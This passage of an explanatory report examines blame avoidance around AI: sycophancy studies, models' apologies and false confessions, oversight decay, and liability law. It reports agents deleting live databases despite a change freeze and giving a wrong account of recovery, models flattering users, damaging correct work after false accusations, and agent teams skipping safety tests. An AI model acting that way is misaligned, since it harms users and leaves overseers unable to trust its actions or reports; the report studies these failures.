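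The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the way the user was leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although this difference could be due to chance (p < 0.10). The choice of model mattered more, as participants were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

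Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Each favoured the user's leaning on average, but none was as sycophantic as the version with the special instructions. Models released since 2024 showed no trend towards more sycophancy.

Sycophancy also did less harm than experts had feared. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although 82% of the 249 researchers who made predictions had expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on how far apart people were. The likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot passes on useful information.

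These findings may be compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two teams compared different chatbots. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as leading commercial products with one that disapproved of the user. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with an unusually sycophantic one. People may well like models more as the models become less disapproving, up to about the level of today's products, and then stop liking them more or start to find them tiresome.

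The conversations also differed in subject. People who described a quarrel had already done something they might regret, which the chatbot could excuse. Those estimating a tax bill had not yet decided anything, and a chatbot that only agreed with them was little help when a wrong answer could cost them a bonus.

Finally, the teams measured demand differently. Cheng and colleagues showed each person only one kind of chatbot and asked how likely they were to return to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants tried both kinds and then chose between them, with a small chance that their choice would take effect. The second method is closer to how people behave in a market, but the researchers did not offer the choice to people who had just sought reassurance about something they had done.

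This suggests that selection by users may drive out models that criticise them without rewarding ever more flattery. Models would then continue to excuse people about as readily as they do now, which is already more readily than most humans do. But the comparison of 102 models does not settle this, because it measured support for people's plans rather than excuses for their mistakes.

### Apologies that concede nothing

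A model's apology can protect its user from blame only if other people take it seriously, and they have good reason not to, because it is poor evidence that the model made a mistake. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with messages such as "That's completely false". The models apologised in 33% of their 32,340 replies, but kept their original answer in 59% of those apologies.

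When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to a doctor or another outside authority in 57% of replies. For legal advice, the figure was 49%. These replies deflect fault from the model, because if someone followed the advice anyway and it turned out badly, the record would show that the model had told them to ask a professional.

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, sometimes accept fault for things they did not do. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task correctly or take over correct work, then blamed that work for a later problem. For example, a manager might say that a security certificate the agent had set up was causing errors. The agent could see why the work had been done that way, but not the outside information needed to establish whether it had caused the problem. The right response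 was to leave the work unchanged and ask for evidence.

The 14 models varied enormously. These are five of them:

| Model | Accepted the false accusation, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

A user who wanted a written confession from some of these models could often get one just by accusing the model. Accusations from someone in authority were more effective. The software around the model also mattered, as GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 41% of false accusations in one coding tool and 55% in another. Instructing two of the models to demand checkable evidence before undoing verified work more than halved the severity of their false confessions. A company could therefore make its agents less likely to take the blame without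 changing the model.

This does not quite test whether a model takes the blame for its user. The accusations were false, but the real cause usually lay in a remote system rather than in a mistake by the accuser. Nobody seems to have published a test in which the user plainly made the error, as the accountant did with the exchange rate.

Other research gives mixed hints about what such a test would find. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of people or AI agents chose safer or riskier locations in a game and then divided the credit or blame for the result. People who chose the safer location claimed 47% of the credit for a success but accepted only 30% of the blame for a failure. Agents in the same position took about 43% of the credit and nearly the same share of the blame. An agent might therefore accept more blame than a cautious human colleague would. But agents chose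 the exact middle of the scale in 74% of rounds, so they may have been giving a default answer.

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a bias in language models that resembles a human one. A model in the agent's role tends to attribute a failure to circumstances, while a model in an observer's role tends to attribute it to the agent. If so, an employee who wants the AI to take the blame might do better to have a second model review the first one's work.

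Developers have some commercial reason to make models accept responsibility. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' apologies, cites earlier research in which robots that accepted responsibility for an error kept more of people's trust than robots that blamed something else. The study's own participants distinguished between the code, the programmers and the company, so a chatbot's apology may not stop people from blaming the company.

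### Two confessions that became news

In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software company. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that this was "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025). It also wrote that it had "panicked" (Tom's Hardware).

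The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, because it turned out to be wrong. A press report quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* concluded that the incident was not a catastrophic software failure, and warned that people may misunderstand what coding agents can do.

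The confession did not protect Replit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This suggests that one cause was the agent's access to live data, which had little to do with panic.

In a similar case in April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, described it on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The confession listed the safety rules the agent had broken. The post received more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS later recovered its data.

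TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. Railway, the company that hosted the data, let a single command delete a database without confirmation and stored the backups in the same place. Access tokens with broad permissions also let the agent reach the live environment from a test one.

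In both cases the customer published the confession, and it supported the customer's complaint against a supplier. Users may want a model that takes the blame, but the risk of bad publicity gives developers a reason to discourage confessions, at least after serious failures.

Neither case shows that an agent's confession reduces blame for its users. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold an employee more responsible when the teammate is an AI, but their stories left it unclear who had made the mistake. A confession would make that clearer, and might reverse the result. Nguyen and colleagues review earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had made an error. In another, they blamed automated drivers more. In a third, people attributed more wrongdoing to an AI when its failure was moral, but their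 judgments of the organisation and users behind it did not change in the same way. People may therefore blame a model that confesses without blaming its user any less.

### From private users to organisations

Nearly all the evidence on excuses comes from people using chatbots for themselves. When someone asks about a quarrel with a friend, the same person has usually chosen the chatbot, reads its answer and feels any guilt. In a hospital, the people involved want different things from the same reply. A procurement team might buy the model, a nurse might use it, and a ward manager might have to explain a mistake to the patient's family.

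| Who | If the model tells the nurse she did nothing wrong | If the model accepts fault in writing |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | She feels less guilty, but her manager may still blame her | She has something to show her manager |
| The ward manager | The nurse may be less likely to report the mistake | The manager can blame the software, or may have to explain why staff relied on it |
| The procurement team | Little changes unless complaints follow | It looks as if they bought a bad system |
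| The developer | The nurse may rate the model highly | The hospital may complain or cancel |

A hospital's procurement team has little reason to pay for a model that excuses nurses, and some reason to avoid one that accepts fault for them. If staff who feel blameless stop reporting errors, the hospital can't fix them. Evidence that private users like being excused doesn't show that organisations would buy models that excuse their staff.

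People whose own money is at stake may also dislike flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT. One user who relied on it for a startup tested it with deliberately weak ideas and complained that it was a "yes man" that approved them all. A hired manager, who would bear less of the loss from a bad plan than a founder would, might be glad to have a written endorsement on file. Other Reddit users wanted affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation.

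Organisations could still end up with models that excuse their staff. Developers sell companies many of the same models that they offer to the public, so behaviour learned from private users' ratings can reach a hospital that never asked for it. In this case the pressure would come from consumers rather than from organisations trying to avoid blame.

Staff could then use those habits selectively. A nurse who describes her own mistake to a model is likely to get a gentler verdict than a manager who describes the same mistake as someone else's. If both file the answers they get, the hospital will have two assessments from the same model, and neither will show how much it depended on who asked.

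## What blame avoidance does to human oversight of AI

Organisations that worry about an AI system's mistakes often ask a person to check its decisions. This oversight works only if the reviewer can actually correct or stop the system and has a duty to do so. But a reviewer can be blamed for a bad correction, so agreeing with the system is often safer. If reviewers agree for that reason, the organisation will have a formal safeguard that catches few mistakes.

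### How checking fades

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide 1,000 claims a month, and the model gets 50 of them wrong. An official reviews every decision. At first, the official spots 30 of the 50 mistakes and overrides them.

Then the official overrides the model to approve a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, and a manager asks for an explanation. Nobody asks about the honest claimants whom the official and the model both refused. The office starts to require a written reason for every override, but not for agreeing with the model. The official now overrides the model only when a mistake is easy to prove. Since the official's doubts rarely change a decision, reading each file closely comes to seem pointless.

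| What the official does | Overrides per month | Error rate suggested by overrides | Mistakes that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every mistake they spot | 30 | 3% | 20 |
| Corrects only what is easy to prove | 10 | 1% | 40 |
| Barely reads the files | 3 | 0.3% | 47 |

The office's records make the model look ten times more accurate than before, although it hasn't improved. A manager who believes those records may give the official more cases and expect the official to have a very good reason for disagreeing with a system that seems to be right 99.7% of the time. If the developer retrains the model on the office's final decisions, the model will also learn the uncorrected mistakes as right answers.

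Nobody in this example wants a worse service. The official is responding to the same kind of incentive as the bail judge who weighs the blame for each possible mistake. If wrongly overriding the model brings three times as much blame as wrongly agreeing with it, an official who cares only about blame should override it only when more than 75% sure that it is wrong, whereas one who wants to get the most claims right should override it whenever they are more than 50% sure.

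The decline also depends on mistakes staying hidden. If most wrongly refused claimants appealed, the office would soon find out how often the model was wrong.

### Workers who have to defend the AI

There is some evidence that workers need a reason to disagree with an AI but not to agree with it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance or management. One of them, a recruiting director, said the team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

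The doctors in the study, by contrast, described judging the AI's output and sometimes rejecting it as a normal part of their work. This suggests that the pressure to agree comes from how an organisation uses a system, not from AI itself. But each way of working appeared in only one sector, so the contrast could also come from differences between the professions.

Bank employees had the least room to disagree. An automated system approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers without knowing the reasons. Lee and colleagues call such workers "explainers-of-record". Two branch managers thought the system had misjudged customers whose bankruptcies followed medical problems or natural disasters, but the managers had few ways to add this information or change the result.

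Other workers quietly ignored the AI. An employee of a multinational chain said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check on them, then went back to doing what they wanted. This suggests that they complied to avoid trouble.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a larger project suggests a similar pattern. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Having to explain decisions tended to put pressure on employees to accept the AI's answer when they could not keep learning from the people they explained those decisions to.

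### Blame avoidance and automation bias

Reviewers may also agree with a faulty system because they trust it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. The participants had anchored on the score, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little.

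A reviewer may approve an AI system's decision because automation bias leads them to believe it is right, or because they believe it is wrong but want to avoid blame for overriding it. The record of the approval looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Evidence of the system's mistakes might help a reviewer with automation bias, but a reviewer who is avoiding blame already suspects those mistakes and needs to know that an honest override will not be punished.

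Some professionals do not seem to trust AI much. In a survey of 65 radiologists, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading of a scan, but only 3% when it disagreed. If radiologists like these changed a reading to match the AI, trust would be a poor explanation. However, the survey asked about attitudes and did not measure how often they changed their readings.

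Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were also wary of the legal risk if their own assessment did not match the AI's recommendation. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" But another expected that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if a patient died, so fear of blame does not always lead doctors to agree with the AI.

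Researchers could separate the two motives by asking reviewers for a private opinion of each case before their official decision, and paying them if that opinion was accurate. They could then tell some reviewers that a manager would see every override, and tell some how often the system was wrong.

| What the researchers would look at | If reviewers trust the system too much | If reviewers are avoiding blame |
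|---|---|---|
| Private opinions | Match the official decisions, including the mistaken ones | Often differ from the official decisions |
| Telling reviewers the system's error rate | Fewer mistaken agreements | Little change |
| Showing overrides to a manager | Little change | More mistaken agreements |

Reviewers would have to give their private opinion before learning who would see their decision, because expecting scrutiny might make them study the case harder. The researchers should also record how long each review took. A reviewer who spent five seconds on a long file may have been tired or overworked, and may not have formed an opinion to suppress.

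### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

A reviewer's fear of disagreeing with an AI system is justified only if other people punish disagreement. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her. The analysis covered 1,356 Americans, who each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

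In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the verdict to a jury. Higher scores mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

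| Who judged the doctor | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted unusual dose | Rejected unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| Germans | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

In all four groups, participants judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting a standard recommendation than for accepting it. Part of that penalty was for giving an unusual dose, but the AI's support mattered too. In the first study, the AI's support raised ratings of the doctor's decision by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while choosing the standard dose raised them by only 0.68. Participants therefore thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice than to give the standard dose against it.

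The AI's support made much less difference to Americans in the later study, at 0.42 points. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. The two studies used different recruitment methods and question wording, so the drop may not reflect a real change in opinion, but it doesn't support the prediction.

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups in the later study judged doctors who accepted it about the same as doctors who rejected it. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept conventional advice but little reason to resist unconventional advice, even though a second opinion may matter most when the advice is unconventional.

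These results show how people judge a doctor after a patient has been harmed. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's risk also depends on how likely harm is. A doctor who is confident that the AI's advice would hurt a patient still has good reason to reject it.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Radiologists face a more obvious risk, because a scan can later prove that the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes Michael Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist misses a brain bleed and the patient sues.

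When the story did not mention AI, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient against the radiologist who had missed the bleed. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed it and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore hurt the radiologist much more than sharing an AI's mistake helped.

The jurors' view of the AI's accuracy also mattered. When the AI had missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its "no bleed" results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI gets everything right, and says they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

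Juries would see a misleading selection of the disagreements between radiologists and AI, because no patient sues over a false alarm that a radiologist rightly ignored. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 emergency scans. In eight patients, at least one of the three AI systems found bleeding that two radiologists had both missed. In another 209 cases, a radiologist or an AI system had suspected a bleed that wasn't there, and the AI's false alarms were often easy to dismiss. When a radiologist wrongly ignores a warning, it may be easy to find later, since some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

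In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiments, argues that radiologists are under pressure to agree with AI because contradicting it has become so risky for them. He warns that patients then pay for unnecessary scans and tests, and worry.

Having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result, as well as after, could reduce the penalty. Penn State describes a follow-up in which the AI always flags the bleed and the radiologist always overrules it. Jurors found against the radiologist in 74.7% of cases when the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in 52.9% when the radiologist also read it beforehand, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. With 282 participants, a gap this large would rarely arise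 by chance (p = 0.0002).

Jurors probably saw the extra reading as a sign of care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but the radiologist had overruled the machine in both versions. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the extra reading to improve accuracy, because radiologists form their own opinion before the AI can influence them. If so, reading twice could both protect radiologists from blame and make them better at checking the AI, though it takes longer.

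### Where deference does not help

The public seems to treat judges differently from doctors. In the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, following an algorithm did not reduce a judge's blame for releasing a dangerous driver, and may have increased it slightly. One possible reason is that people expect a judge to make a personal decision, whereas mock jurors assessing doctors had to consider what other reasonable doctors would have done. A hospital's routine use of an AI system is some evidence of that. No one has compared the two professions in a single experiment, so differences between the scenarios could also explain the results.

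*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that if AI becomes part of standard medical care, doctors could be sued for ignoring it and feel pressured to defer to it against their own judgment.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments require a person to review an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can make matters worse. He argues that people generally cannot do the checking the rules require (Green, 2022). The promise of human review still creates "a false sense of security", so a government agency can adopt a flawed tool without fixing it. When the tool fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

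Reviewers often lack time. For example, Green noted that people who check an algorithm's decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

A formal right to refuse may also add little to human oversight. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them between one and six actions to choose from. They could also reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Under a rule that required only the option to refuse, this would count as oversight, even for participants who had a single action to approve.

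Those participants also made the best decisions, because the AI had been set up to remove unsafe actions. The human reviewer added little safety in this case but could still have been blamed for a crash.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve the algorithm. This would move responsibility from the person overseeing the algorithm to the people who chose it. Agencies would still be tempted to avoid blame, because they could answer later complaints by saying that the public had approved.

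### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green describes bad oversight, and that trained reviewers with enough time and authority do better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective reviewer: the power to change the outcome, access to the necessary information, self-control and fitting intentions. An organisation can provide the power and information, but blame avoidance undermines the intentions, because a reviewer who meets the other three requirements may still prefer the decision that is easiest to defend.

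The best field evidence on overrides comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random choice when they overrode the algorithm, but the best 10% improved on it, which shows that skilled people can catch its mistakes.

Those people are hard to identify in advance. The good and bad judges had similar experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. In a survey, however, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. An organisation that wants good reviewers therefore has to check whether their overrides turn out to be right, not just how often they override.

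Fear of blame could therefore improve decisions in the benefits office if most of the official's overrides were mistakes. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees.

Written reasons could help an organisation tell good reviewers from bad ones, but only if someone reads the reasons and compares them with later outcomes. If reviewers must give a reason for overriding the AI but not for agreeing with it, the requirement mainly discourages overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests reviewing agreements as well as disagreements. In the benefits office's worst month, 47 of the 997 decisions that the official approved were wrong. Suppose a second official re-examined 100 of them at random and spotted 60% of the mistakes, as the first official originally did. They would find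 about three, enough to suggest that the true error rate was far above the apparent 0.3%. Officials would also know that they might have to explain an agreement.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that when responsibility disappears, the cause is poor design rather than AI itself. They want clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that a system is working. They also warn that replacing many officials with identical systems could remove the differences of opinion that lead people to question instructions or report wrongdoing. Their account of what good oversight needs is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often organisations achieve it.

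There is particularly little evidence about insurance and benefits. UnitedHealth says that about 122 doctors decide doubtful cases, but that doesn't show how long they spend on each one or how often they reject the algorithm's projection. Insurers could publish both figures. If doctors typically spent one minute on files that took 20 minutes to read, their signatures would be poor evidence of oversight, however well qualified they were.

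### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also neglect to check their work when they share responsibility for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, testing five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build software to decide which intensive-care patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

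Each team had a manager and eight programmers. Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built software that caught a share of sepsis cases that was, on average, 59 percentage points lower than that caught by a single agent's software. For the other models, the gap ranged from about 1 to 36 points. The second task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, so more capable models were not consistently better or worse.

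In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for differences in testing, finding and fixing problems, the gap fell to 4 points and was not statistically significant. This supports the explanation that responsibility had become diffuse, although these differences explained much less of the gap in the news task.

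Group chats and peer review did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

This resembles an office in which everyone assumes that someone else has checked, but the resemblance is not evidence about human organisations. The agents had no jobs or reputations to protect. Developers also train models to follow instructions closely, so an agent that ignored a problem outside its assigned task may have been doing what it was told. If teams of agents can neglect safety without fearing blame, the same neglect among employees does not prove that they fear it.

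The remedy may not work the same way for people. SmarterArticles reports recent management advice to "name a human accountable for every decision". The safety lead in the experiment could inspect and change the whole system, and had nothing to lose by doing so. An employee who is named accountable without that power would be in much the same position as the bank staff who had to explain loan refusals they could not reverse.

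## Laws and contracts that decide who answers for AI errors

An employee who approves an AI system's decisions rarely has the money to compensate the people they harm, so those people usually sue the organisation or the developer. Whoever has to pay has a reason to care about errors. Liability could therefore reduce demand for systems that protect people from blame, but only if it affects the people who choose the systems.

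### How full liability changes the choice

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions using an AI system. A plain system would make 50 errors, and one that protects the company from blame would make 80. Each error would do $10,000 of harm. If the protective system let the company escape 40% of its liability, its errors would cost the company $480,000, compared with $500,000 for the plain system. The company would save $20,000 by choosing the system that did $300,000 more harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm regardless of what the AI did, the protective system would cost it $800,000, and it would choose the plain one.

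This works less well if few victims claim. If one in ten did, the plain system would cost the company $50,000 and the protective one $80,000, and a modest discount on the protective system could make up the difference. A protective system may also discourage claims by giving convincing reasons for its decisions. If only 6% of its victims claimed, it would cost the company $48,000, less than the plain system. In the dispute over nH Predict, patients allegedly appealed only about 0.2% of denials.

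Full liability may also not affect the manager who chose the system. If the damages come out of the legal department's budget and nobody traces them back to the purchase, the manager is still blamed less with the protective system and has no reason to change suppliers.

Under negligence rules, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it may have to pay even if it was careful. Negligence rules therefore give companies a reason to collect evidence of care, such as dated logs and signed reviews. A system that produces impressive records may be worth buying under these rules even if it makes more mistakes, but the records are worth much less under strict liability.

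### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for travel to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before travelling.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in its chatbot's reply to the correct policy. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

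The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its rulings do not bind other courts, but the case shows that a company may get little legal protection from blaming its own software. The sum was too small to change an airline's choice of chatbot unless many other customers made similar claims.

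### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since barred this kind of defence. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The bill that added this section, AB 316, became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and has been in force since January 2026.

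The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which such a defence had succeeded, so the law mainly prevents a future problem. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed, according to a California Legislature analysis. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and argue that another person or company was at fault.

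The ban therefore stops a company from blaming the machine, but the company can still blame other people. A hospital could not argue that its diagnostic system acted alone, but it could argue that an independent doctor should have caught the mistake. Victims still have to prove their case in the usual way. If that means proving negligence, good records remain as useful to the hospital as before.

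### Workday and the employers who use it

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued the company instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

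In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed Mobley's main claims against Workday to proceed. American discrimination law covers an employer's "agents" as well as the employer. Lin reasoned that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated the traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others to its software. Mobley said that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had read his application.

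Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated.

If other courts accept the agency argument, a developer will not be able to avoid liability just by pointing out that its customer makes the final decision, and the customer will still be liable too, because employers remain responsible for their own hiring. To reduce its risk, a developer could have its software rank applicants and require a recruiter to click "reject". But Lin's reasoning also covered recommendations, so the extra click might not protect the developer.

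### Colorado's division of fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. If such a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide liability among the system's developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

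Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 because a screening tool discriminated. If the court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%, their shares are $70,000 and $30,000. But the developer is liable under this section only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If the employer went against the developer's instructions and used an interview-scheduling tool to reject applicants, the developer would normally owe nothing under this section.

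Employers therefore have a reason to buy tools that developers openly sell for the decision being made, and developers have a reason to describe their products' uses narrowly. The law also does not cover general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and their usage policies forbid that use. An employer that used one to screen applicants anyway would still have to obey ordinary discrimination law.

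Under another rule in section 6-1-1707, using an automated system does not excuse anyone from a legal duty or provide a defence. But the law would add little in a dispute like the one over nH Predict, because the section on fault concerns discrimination and the law has broad exemptions for insurers and healthcare organisations.

The law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026.

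### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union is extending strict liability to software through its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

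Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour it should have found, and the patient gets worse. The patient has to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. It must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

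The directive mainly makes developers liable, not deployers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system and uses it unchanged is not liable under the directive, although a patient may still be able to sue it for negligence under national law. A hospital that develops the system for its own use counts as a manufacturer. This gives hospitals another reason to buy AI instead of building it, in addition to the milder public reaction that researchers found in the Netherlands.

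It also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. If a model wrongly refuses someone a loan or a job, that person usually cannot claim under it, because losing money or an opportunity is not enough. Many of the decisions for which organisations might want protection from blame are of this kind.

### Duties to oversee AI

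The EU's AI Act deals with oversight, not compensation. Deployers of "high-risk" systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

The EU has postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026, which amended the AI Act as part of a package to simplify the rules. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

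### A federal proposal in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would suit cases in which an AI agent chooses a harmful method that its user never asked for. In experiments, people tend to blame the AI itself in such cases, but an AI cannot pay compensation. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and would not override stronger state laws. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

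The main rules differ in whose incentives they change:

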